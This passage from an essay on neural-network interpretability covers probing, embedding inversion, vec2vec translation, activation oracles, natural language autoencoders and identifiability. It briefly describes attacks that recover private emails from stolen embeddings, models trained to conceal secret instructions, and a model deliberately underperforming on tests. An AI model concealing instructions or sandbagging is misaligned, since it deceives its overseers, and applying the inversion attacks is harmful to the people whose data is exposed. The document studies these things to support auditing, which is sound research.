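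The control also changed a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may simply make words easier to tell apart, which helps a probe memorise.

Later researchers agreed that a baseline was needed but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that a control task doesn't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution to that task is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of fitting a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test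 in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that random labels don't remove the representation's contribution, because a vector that identifies the word already contains the information the control task needs.

Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections, mostly in more specific forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained a second set of probes on success labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where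 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This control rules out position alone as the explanation for the probes' scores, which seems a better use of control tasks than a single measure of selectivity for every probe.

A selective linear probe does reveal a little about format, because it shows that a weighted sum of the vector's entries is enough to read the content. In the months example, a linear probe that separates December, January and February from the rest of the year rules out the number line, but not the circle or the on/off code. A powerful nonlinear probe would succeed with all three formats, so it would rule out none.

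### Recovering the whole text

A probe recovers one property at a time, but other researchers have tried to recover the entire input, starting with text embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that a model computes for a whole text. Companies store embeddings in databases to search for texts with similar meanings. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct texts from their embeddings through repeated attempts. The reconstructions were approximate, and each embedding model needed its own reconstruction network, but the work gave strong evidence that an embedding can expose the text behind it.

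Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, made a stronger claim about models that generate text. They proved that, under standard conditions, these models are injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce exactly the same vector at the last token.

The proof takes any two inputs and treats the distance between their last vectors as a function of the model's weights. It covers models that compute their vectors from very smooth operations, such as sums, products and exponentials. The distance must therefore be either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of choices with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The first possibility is ruled out because one can construct weights that give the two inputs different vectors. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability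 of falling in the zero-volume set. Each training step can stretch and bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any, so the trained weights also have zero probability of falling in that set. Since a model accepts a finite number of inputs, the argument covers all of them at once.

The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They ran 100,000 texts through several models and compared the last vectors in about 5 billion pairs. No two vectors were within a millionth of each other, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 at the last.

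Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered inputs exactly. Suppose someone has the vectors that a model computed at one layer for every token of a secret sentence. The first vector depends only on the first token, so they can run candidate tokens through their own copy of the model until one reproduces that vector. They then find each later token in the same way, using the tokens already recovered. To try promising candidates first, the researchers' program uses the model's gradients, which indicate how the vector would shift if the token changed. On 100 inputs of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors in an average of 28 seconds per input. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. The method needs the vector at every position. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but nobody has an efficient way to do it.

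### Why invertibility doesn't reveal what the network uses

The person recovering the secret sentence keeps running inputs through her copy of the model until the outputs match the secret sentence's vectors. She never learns what any number in those vectors means. The procedure would work equally well if the model represented the months as points on a circle, as points on a number line or in an on/off code, because all three give every month a different vector.

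It would even work on an untrained model. The theorem covers the random weights that a model has before training, so an untrained network also assigns a different vector to every input. Any format that a network acquires through training must therefore do more than keep inputs distinct.

Two vectors can also differ in ways that have almost no effect on the network. Suppose a vector stores the month as a position on a circle, with coordinates of ordinary size, and the day of the week only in the sixth decimal place. Anyone who compares the vectors closely enough can recover the day. But if the next layer multiplies the coordinates by numbers of ordinary size, its output will be practically the same for every day of the week.

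Real networks do discard some differences. Most language models include normalisation steps, which rescale a vector to a standard size, so two vectors that point the same way but differ in length come out practically identical. For this reason, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* distinguishes two senses of invertibility. A network is not invertible if its input can be any list of numbers, because many lists lead to the same output. It is invertible only when the inputs are restricted to real sequences of tokens. Someone looking for the format would want to know exactly which differences the network discards, but they can't learn this from the theorem about token sequences.

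Nikolaou and colleagues think their result gives probing a sound basis, because if a probe fails, the information wasn't missing. That follows, at least for the last vector. But the result also makes some successes less informative. Hewitt and Liang remarked in 2019 that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing. If every last vector identifies its entire input, such a probe is certain to succeed. Researchers can still learn from how simple a probe can be, how few examples it needs, and whether the network's behaviour changes when they edit what the probe reads.

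### Translating one model's vectors into another's

Two embedding models generally give the same sentence completely different vectors. A researcher with a list of sentences and both models' vectors for each could fit a translator from one model's vectors to the other's. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that a translator can be fitted without such a list. They imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings made by an unknown model and can run only a different model.

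The vec2vec method trains a translator network on a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from two sets of texts with none in common. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator is adjusted until the discriminator can't. The translator could still produce vectors that look genuine but belong to the wrong texts, so training also requires that a vector translated into the other model's space and back returns to where it started, and that two texts that are similar in one model remain equally similar after translation. In one pair of models, dropping either requirement reduced the translations to roughly chance level.

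Jha and colleagues tested each translation by ranking 8,192 candidate vectors by how close they were to it. When they translated from a model called Granite to one called GTR, the correct vector ranked first 99 per cent of the time, although the two models' raw vectors matched no better than chance. Results for some other pairs were less impressive, because the models were built on the same underlying network and their vectors already matched without translation. Results were much weaker for CLIP, a model trained partly on images. Translations from Granite to CLIP ranked the correct vector first 35 per cent of the time, and those from a model called GTE almost never did. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

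High similarity between a translated vector and its target is weak evidence that the translation is correct. For Granite and GTE, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to the correct ones, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A baseline that matched almost no texts correctly still reached 0.85. Presumably most GTE vectors point in roughly the same direction whatever the text is about, so even a wrong translation scores high.

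The translated vectors were good enough to reveal private information. Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron and applied an existing inversion method to the results. For the best pair of models, the reconstructions revealed information from 80 per cent of the emails, as judged by a language model. The translator had trained on general questions and answers based on Wikipedia, but it also preserved the meaning of medical terms, such as "alveolar periostitis", that never appeared in that data.

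None of this required anyone to describe either model's format, and the translator doesn't supply a description. If two models both hold the months on a circle, or both use an on/off code, a translator can map one model's version onto the other's. Its success alone doesn't show which format they share. The translator is also a nonlinear network, so it could in principle convert an on/off code into a circle. The requirement to preserve similarities discourages this, since the two formats put different distances between the months.

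The method may depend on the parts of the data that are hardest to describe. If all texts were about months, with the months equally common and evenly spaced on a circle, twelve different rotations would align the two circles, and there would be no way to tell which was correct. A translator without paired examples needs irregularities, such as a cluster of texts about Christmas near December, to identify the correct rotation. A person trying to state the format would look for the regular pattern, which these irregularities obscure.

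Methods that allow only simple transformations give clearer evidence about geometry. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the nonlinear translator with a linear one. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) is stricter and allows only rotations and reflections, which leave every distance and angle unchanged. It builds embeddings from brain scans of people looking at photographs and translates one person's embeddings into another's without paired examples. If such a transformation is enough, the two sets of points must have much the same shape, but this doesn't show what the shape is.

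Embeddings are also a favourable case because an embedding model is meant to place texts with similar meanings close together, so its designers have decided part of its geometry in advance. The middle layers of a model that generates text have no such requirement.

### What the models might be converging on

Jha and colleagues explain their results with a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed the original hypothesis in 2024, suggesting that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The strong version adds that one can learn this shared structure and use it to translate between representations without paired examples.

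If the hypothesis is right, a format found in one network should carry over to others, which makes the search for formats much more rewarding. But several studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt how much the networks share.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measures of similarity favour large models. When vectors have many dimensions and the sample is small, two unrelated sets of vectors will look somewhat alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score well. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance, and compared the real scores with the shuffled ones.

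They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. A standard measure that compares how the two models arrange all the points had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For a measure of whether the two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which items were near each other, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since models that shared a whole geometry would share their neighbours too.

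The difference matters for studying format because two networks could preserve the same neighbours and still need different arithmetic. For example, when the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, a rotation by 90 degrees moves every month forward by three. If the circle is dented into a kidney shape, and the dent is shallow enough, each month keeps the same two neighbours. But the rotation no longer moves every month forward by three, so a later layer would have to compute the month three months later in a different way.

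These results don't directly contradict vec2vec, because Gröger and colleagues compared language models with image and video models, while vec2vec works best between two text models. But the results make it risky to treat vec2vec's success as evidence about neural networks in general.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* gives theoretical support for a conditional version of the hypothesis. It considers networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. Under the paper's assumptions, two such networks, one trained on images and one on text, learn the same representation up to a rotation if the same states of the world connect the pairs of views they train on. If each pair instead consists of two corrupted copies of a single image or text, the network learns a representation specific to images or to text. On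 this account, convergence depends on how engineers choose the training pairs.

Researchers also disagree about what the hypothesis means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that they haven't agreed on what the representations converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that the underlying reality in Huh and colleagues' account isn't a representation, so representations couldn't come to match it.

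Even the original hypothesis leaves the format open. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states it as convergence "up to some transform", so how much of the format is preserved depends on the transform. A rotation preserves a circle, but an arbitrary transform can turn it into almost any shape. The framework treats it as a separate assumption, not a result of convergence, that features have their own directions or that only a few are active at once.

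### Describing vectors in words

Verbal decoders produce the easiest results to understand because their output is ordinary language. *Neural Babel*, a small experiment, shows what the task involves when the researchers know all the possible contents. They trained one network, the speaker, to take five coloured shapes, some selected by a rule such as "red and circle", and send twelve numbers to a second network, the listener. The listener used the numbers to pick out the selected shapes and was right 99.56 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a third network to translate the twelve numbers into the rule, in up to three words.

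The translator got the whole rule right 38.17 per cent of the time, and only 61 per cent of its outputs were meaningful rules. Some wrong rules picked out the correct shapes, and counting these as right raised the score to 43.24 per cent, or 70.81 per cent among the meaningful rules alone. The listener's success shows that the messages contained the necessary information, so the translations were poor mostly because the translator had difficulty assembling three words. Someone who had only the translations might have concluded that the messages were vague.

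The experiment's one finding about format came from examining the vectors directly. Messages about the same rule had an average similarity of 0.908, but messages about different rules were almost as similar, at 0.865. When the researchers subtracted the average of all the messages, the figures fell to 0.246 and −0.069. Every message the speaker sent had contained much the same large vector, and the differences between rules were in the remainder.

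Decoders for large language models usually start from a copy of the model under study. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 and called it LatentQA. They collected activations from a model that had received hidden instructions, such as "talk like a pirate", and trained a second model to answer questions about those instructions from the activations alone.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the training to about a million examples of several kinds. In some, the decoder had to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In others, it had to reproduce the words just before or after the ones that had produced the activations. To ask a question, the researchers write a prompt with placeholder tokens and add the activation vectors to the decoder's own vectors at those tokens. The decoder then answers in words.

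The researchers tested the activation oracle on models in which other researchers had planted secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models followed an instruction while concealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of that kind. Methods that didn't use the internals, such as starting a sentence with "The secret is" and letting the model finish it, did better than the oracle on one of the three tests with planted secrets.

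This is good evidence that the oracles extract real information, because the secrets appeared nowhere in the text that produced the activations and the oracles had never trained on models with planted secrets. But an oracle that names the word 21 per cent of the time is usually wrong, so an auditor who didn't already know the secret would need another way to tell which answers were right.

The oracle can read the vectors largely because it began as a copy of the model that produced them, so its weights already suited that model's format. The researchers could use this ability without describing it. In one experiment, they gave the oracle only the difference between a model's vectors before and after additional training on risky financial advice. The oracle identified the subject of the training even when the prompt had nothing to do with finance. This is a small clue to the format, because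 it is what one would expect if the training had added a fairly consistent component to the vectors.

Results of this kind can be hard to reproduce and sensitive to the wording of a prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that its researchers couldn't get LatentQA to work from the published code and trained model. They didn't count this as a failure of the method, since a broken copy would produce the same result. They instead tried an untrained decoder, inserting a vector that summarised a scientific abstract into a prompt. The model replied that the document was empty when asked what it was about, but generated some relevant material when the prompt read as the opening of an abstract. Both prompts used the same kind of vector, so the first reply wasn't evidence that the vector contained no information.

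### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that doesn't need those answers. The system, called an NLA, has two language models. The first describes an activation vector in words, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. According to Anthropic's summary for a wider audience, *natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions are uninformative at first and improve as the reconstructions do.

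A close reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the vector, but not that the description is true in the ordinary sense of its words. Because the two models learn together, they could in principle come to use a phrase such as "a quiet evening" for vectors about unpaid invoices, and the reconstruction would be just as close. A more ordinary problem is that the first model can invent a detail and the second can learn to ignore it, so the detail doesn't make the reconstruction any worse.

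Invented details are common. According to a critical essay that circulated among safety researchers, Anthropic measured confabulation rates of between 35 and 75 per cent. The essay attributes this partly to the decoder's ability to write anything, including things that the vector doesn't contain, which a simple probe cannot do. The choice of layer also matters. In one test on a model with a planted fault, an NLA attached to an unsuitable layer missed the fault.

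Defenders of verbal decoders reply that a reading can be useful without a theory of the format. If a reading suggests that a model is concealing an instruction, an auditor can search the training data for the instruction or check whether the model behaves as though it had one. Anthropic's paper recommends NLAs mainly for producing such hypotheses. Barez and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" school of interpretability, whose members judge methods by how well they do on practical tasks, and contrast it with an "ambitious" school, whose members aim to understand the mechanism completely.

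Others add that simple methods can also mislead. One researcher directly read the weights of a small network that predicted text letter by letter, and concluded that it had learned to match opening and closing brackets. A few test sentences showed that it only followed the most recent bracket and didn't track how many were open. On this view, a claim should be judged by whether anyone can test it, however complicated the tool that produced it.

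That is a good defence for claims that someone can check by other means, and it supports using decoders to decide where to look. It is weaker for the claims safety researchers most want to settle. If a decoder's output indicates that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, the model's behaviour may look the same whether or not the output is correct, and there is no second record of the model's intentions. Knowing how the model encodes the relevant content would then give an auditor a separate way to check the decoder.

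### Predicting how an untested content will be encoded

Holding back some of the months guards against seeing a circle in the vectors that isn't there. It also helps distinguish recovering a vector's content from understanding its format. Suppose the researcher withholds every sentence about December while she develops her method, and must predict where December's vector will lie before she looks.

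If the months lie on a number line, December should be one step beyond November. If they lie on a circle, December should be at (1, 0), between November at (0.87, −0.50) and January at (0.87, 0.50). If the format is an on/off code, we can't predict which new direction December will take, but it should be equally far from all the other months. These predictions differ, so the result can show that at least two of the formats are wrong.

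Most of the methods for reading content make no such prediction. A probe that sorts vectors into the other eleven months has no output for December, so it will assign each sentence about December to one of those eleven. The injectivity theorem implies only that inputs about December will have different vectors from other inputs. An activation oracle could well output "December", since the word appeared in its original training data, but only if it is given the vector.

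Vec2vec comes closer. It translated medical terms absent from its training data, in effect predicting where a second model would put untested content. But it needed the first model's vector for the same content, so it predicted one unexplained encoding from another.

The second half of an NLA turns a description in words into a vector. A researcher could keep December out of its training, give it a description of a December sentence, and compare the vector it produces with the real one. If the two matched, she could use it to predict the network's encodings, which would be useful for targeted edits. But the network itself already produces December's vector perfectly whenever she runs it on a sentence about December. She would not learn from either one whether the months lie on a circle.

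A successful prediction is therefore evidence of understanding only if it follows from a scheme that somebody wrote down without using anything from the withheld cases. McCoy and colleagues' format met this condition for one withheld combination, "scientist" as the subject.

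## What theory says about whether a format can be identified

More than one scheme could correctly predict December's vector. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence fixes its value, but evidence about a network's features always leaves some freedom. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for a set of answers that fit the evidence equally well. If the answers differ only in the order of the features, the difference doesn't matter. But if a feature represents the month in one answer and a mixture of the month and the temperature in another, the evidence hasn't settled what most researchers want to know.

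### Two accounts of the same vectors

Suppose a network that processes sound represents speech and music linearly. Speech has the direction (2, 0) and music has the direction (1, 1). A clip with speech at strength 3 and music at strength 1 then produces the vector

3 × (2, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (7, 1).

Another researcher thinks the two directions are (2, 0) and (3, 1). She can account for the same vector too:

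2 × (2, 0) + 1 × (3, 1) = (7, 1).

Her first strength is the strength of speech minus the strength of music, and her second is the strength of music. The same substitution works for every clip, so she can't tell the two accounts apart, however many clips she examines. Her direction for speech is right, but the strength she measures for it is wrong.

In general, we can write x = Mf, where x is the activation vector, f lists the strengths of the features, and each column of the table M is one feature's direction. For any invertible table A,

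x = Mf = (MA)(A⁻¹f).

In the example, M has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Their product MA has rows (2, 3) and (0, 1). Its columns are the second researcher's directions, and A⁻¹ turns the strengths (3, 1) into (2, 1). Each of the infinitely many choices of A gives an account that reproduces every vector exactly.

Joshi and colleagues point out that this freedom affects any method trained only to rebuild activation vectors. If one half of the method scrambles the features and the other half unscrambles them, the reconstruction is just as good. So a perfect reconstruction can't show that one entry stands for speech and another for music.

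### Assumptions that fix the directions

To choose between the accounts, a researcher has to assume something about the features or collect a different kind of evidence.

She might assume that the features are statistically independent, meaning that she can't use one to predict the other. Suppose speech and music are each present (+1) in half the clips and absent (−1) in the rest, independently, and their directions are perpendicular and equally long. The vectors fall on the four corners of a square. A rival who turns the axes by 45 degrees gets two different features, proportional to the sum and the difference of the original ones. When speech and music agree, the difference is zero, and when they disagree, the sum is zero. The rival's features are therefore dependent, even though they are uncorrelated. Only the original pair is independent, so the assumption rules out the rival's pair.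 Independent component analysis, a technique from signal processing, finds directions in this way.

The argument fails if the features are Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian features with the same spread form a round cloud, which looks the same however we rotate the axes, and the features along the rotated axes are also independent. The technique therefore works only if at most one feature is Gaussian. Independence is also a strong assumption for language, where the month and the temperature, for example, are correlated.

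Sparsity, the assumption that most features are absent most of the time, is often more plausible. If few clips contain both speech and music, most of the vectors lie along two lines through the origin, and those lines give the feature directions. The researcher who took (2, 0) and (3, 1) as the directions would have to describe a clip of pure music, at (1, 1), as −1 × (2, 0) + 1 × (3, 1), which uses two active features instead of one.

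Data from several environments can help even in the Gaussian case. Suppose a second collection of clips has four times the variance in speech but the same variance in music. The sum and difference of speech and music are uncorrelated in the first collection but correlated in the second, while speech and music themselves are uncorrelated in both. The sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi and colleagues, a method of this general kind, learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

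The most direct evidence comes from changing a single feature of the input. If a researcher can add music to a clip and change nothing else, the vector moves by (1, 1), which is the direction of music. Changing only one feature can be hard, as with the shop that opens in November and so may sell Christmas presents. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

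### When the mixing can be curved

The results above assume that the vector is a weighted sum of the features. If the vector can be any invertible function of the features, knowing that the features are independent is no longer enough to identify them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen established this in 1999, and Locatello and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about networks that learn separate features without labels. Joshi and colleagues cite both papers to support the general claim that nobody can recover the underlying variables from unlabelled data without assuming further structure.

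A sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can turn any two continuous measurements into independent features, so finding independent features this way is no evidence that they are the right ones. For example, we can replace each person's height with a percentile, and their weight with a percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the second number is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the two numbers are independent. We could also start with weight and then rank people's heights among those who weigh the same, which gives a different independent pair. Neither pair needs to match the causes that made people tall or heavy.

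### Reasons to expect a linear format, and reasons to doubt it

Much therefore depends on whether networks use weighted sums. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) begin *From superposition to sparse codes* with an experiment on pictures. They took a vision network's vectors for a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the first two vectors was close to the third. Across ten such examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline, whereas the raw pixels showed no such effect. This is surprising, because adding two photographs together only makes a blur.

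To explain it, they use a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. The theorem assumes that a few hidden variables determine what is in each picture, and that an unknown curved process turns those variables into pixels. A network turns the pixels into a vector, and a linear classifier uses the vector to name the object. If the data arise this way and training finds the best possible network, the vector is a linear function of the hidden variables. The network has then undone the curvature, and only the table A remains undetermined.

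The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible network, which rarely happens in practice, and it covers only the layer that the classifier reads. It also requires the vector to have as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes superposition, which they go on to discuss. The theorem gives good reason to think that linear formats can arise in ordinary training, but it doesn't show that a large language model has one.

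Another reason to expect linear formats is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use content that a weighted sum can read. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* lists successful linear analyses of arithmetic, sentiment, syntax, truthfulness and several other subjects. It reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model used a variable with a nonlinear format. But it also notes that all the studies it lists assumed linearity, and a search confined to linear formats is unlikely to find any other kind.

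On the other side, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that networks compute nonlinear functions, so there is no reason in principle for them to represent information linearly. At least one kind of small network has learned a clearly nonlinear format. Details of the architecture, such as the activation function, may also matter. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives equations for how a measure it calls abstraction develops during training. Under suitable conditions, networks with one smooth activation function end up where the theory of purely linear networks predicts, but networks with the more common function that sets negative results to zero can end up very far from that prediction.

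Some quantities also don't fit on a single direction. Klindt and colleagues give the example of an object's pose, which returns to its starting point after a full turn. The months repeat in the same way. A circle of months is still linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a plane and the vector may be the sum of a part in that plane and other parts. But a method that assigns each feature a single direction will describe the circle badly.

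### How many features fit in a vector

Even a linear format is hard to recover if the network stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a two-dimensional vector stores three features, with speech at (1, 0), music at (0, 1) and singing at (0.7, 0.7). The vector (3, 3) could mean speech and music at strength 3 each, or singing at about 4.3. A researcher who knows all three directions still can't tell which. If she assumes that as few features as possible are active, she will answer "singing", which is wrong if the clip was of someone talking over music.

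Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals from a small number of measurements, says when this kind of guess becomes reliable. If there are N possible features and at most K are active at once, the number of dimensions has to be at least on the order of

K × ln(N ÷ K).

With a million possible features and 100 active, that is 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions. The number of dimensions depends much more on how many features are active than on how many exist. Multiplying the possible features by ten would raise it only to about 1,150, while doubling the active ones would raise it to about 1,700.

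The formula leaves out a constant factor that matters here. With a constant of 1, a million features would fit in the smallest model McCoy and colleagues studied, which has 1,600 dimensions, but with a constant of 6 they wouldn't fit even in the largest, which has 5,376.

The estimate also assumes that the format is linear, that at most 100 features are active at once, and that there is little noise. The directions must be spread out enough that no small group of them can add up to nearly the same vector as another, as speech and music together can resemble singing. Compressed sensing also assumes that whoever recovers the features already knows the directions. Klindt and colleagues call this unrealistic for networks, where researchers have to find the directions too. Learning the directions and strengths together from the vectors is a harder problem, known as sparse coding or blind compressed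 sensing. Theorems guarantee a unique answer to that problem too, up to the order and scale of the features, but only under further conditions.

Even when a unique answer exists, there may be no practical algorithm for finding it. Finding the smallest set of active features is intractable in general, even when the directions are known. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large learned list of directions. It estimates each entry in a single step, taking a weighted sum of the vector and setting the result to zero if it is too low. O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2025 that this method falls short of the best possible recovery. In the singing example, whether singing is active depends on whether speech and music already account for the vector, but the autoencoder computes each entry without using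 its results for the others. Klindt and colleagues suggest that such shortcomings may explain why these methods don't always find the same features twice.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

A researcher can also start with a guess about what the network computes and test it by intervening, instead of extracting features from the vectors. Under causal abstraction, the formal theory of such tests, a network carries out an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network have matching effects. Many researchers hoped that such tests would avoid the problem of probes learning the task themselves.

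In one test, Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

To test whether a network works this way, the researcher trains an alignment map, an invertible function that converts an activation vector into the same number of new coordinates. She reserves some of these coordinates for the variable. Then she runs two sentences through the network, copies the reserved coordinates from one to the other, converts the altered coordinates back into an activation vector, and lets the network continue. The map's score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

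A map that can only rotate the space can only select directions. Sutter and colleagues considered maps that can be any invertible function, and proved that under fairly mild conditions a perfect map exists for every algorithm. The idea is roughly as follows. Different inputs have different vectors, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models at the last token. Each vector therefore identifies its input, so the map can put the value of the algorithm's variable for that input in the reserved coordinates. A swap creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces, so the map can convert that combination into any vector. As long as some vector leads to each possible output, this can be a vector that gives the algorithm's answer, regardless of how the network represents information.

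The theorem also assumes that the network gets the right answers when nobody intervenes, so it doesn't apply to untrained networks, which Sutter and colleagues tested by experiment. On the sentences about giving, a flexible map scored 100 per cent with language models whose weights were still random. It also worked, though less well, with two small trained models that had never learned the task. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of inputs, flexible maps scored over 80 per cent with an untrained network.

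The experimental results didn't completely match the theorem. One algorithm, which copied the first input into its variable, scored about 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited size of their maps. But the main finding undermines any claim that rests on a high score alone. An untrained model hasn't learned who gave what to whom, so the map must have supplied the solution. Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probes had a similar problem, and intervening on the network didn't remove it.

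This difficulty is familiar from philosophy, where Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if we may pair physical states with computational states however we like, almost any object can count as running almost any program.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Rival explanations can also come from sources other than a flexible map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every possibility. Its main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute this from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check for each input being true without the other and accept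 either case.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that gave all the right answers by themselves, and found 85. For each part, they listed every consistent way of treating its neurons as simple logical operations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per part, or over 45,000 explanations in total. They then started with two algorithms and searched for places in the network where interventions matched either one perfectly. They found 159, with at least one for each algorithm.

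Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number found by the first method from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match by the second method. Networks that had to compute several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, but going beyond about four operations didn't reduce the number further.

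These totals are less alarming than they look. Two parts of the network count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. The task also provides very little evidence, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise. Many explanations can agree on all four, much as many keys can fit a message shorter than Shannon's unicity distance. A language model handles far more inputs, which should rule out far more explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working parts in the last few layers of a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models to show why.

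### Ways of narrowing the answers

The most common response is to restrict the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* includes this restriction in its definition, so a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of allowed maps. The restriction can be informative. Sutter and colleagues tested a language model at different points in its training and found that a flexible map succeeded from the start, but a linear map scored almost perfectly only once the model had learned the task. Their intuition was that this favoured a linear format, but they admitted that they couldn't justify it formally.

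Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that no competent model of English follows, under which a sentence about a man takes "is" and a sentence about a woman takes "are". Suppose a vector holds one value for gender, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and another for grammatical number, which produces "is" when negative and "are" when positive. The network never uses gender to choose the verb. A researcher applies an invertible linear map to the vector, giving the coordinates u = gender and v = number − gender. For a sentence about one man, gender and number are both −1, so u is −1 and v is 0. She changes u to +1, its value for a sentence about a woman, and keeps v at 0. Converting back gives number = u + v = +1, so the network produces "are". Gender appears to control the verb, but only because, in the researcher's coordinates,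 changing u while holding v fixed also changes number.

The same thing happened in real models. Maps only slightly more flexible than rotations made the false rule appear to work in the language model Pythia-1b. In Llama-3.1-8B, such maps seemed to find the variable that records whether to carry a one in addition. When the researchers took this variable's value from 18 plus 11, where nothing is carried, and swapped it in while the model was adding 27 and 64, the answer changed from 91 to 81 as predicted. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and deleting two random dimensions made about as little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model relied on those dimensions to carry, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

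Another response is to require the map to generalise. In the experiments on giving, the flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but scored low when the names hadn't appeared in the map's training. So the new cases have to differ from the old ones in a way that would expose a memorised answer, as withholding December would. This test is better at catching an overly flexible map than a parasite feature, because the directions for gender and number are really there and will work for new sentences too. Parasite features need a separate check, such as deletion.

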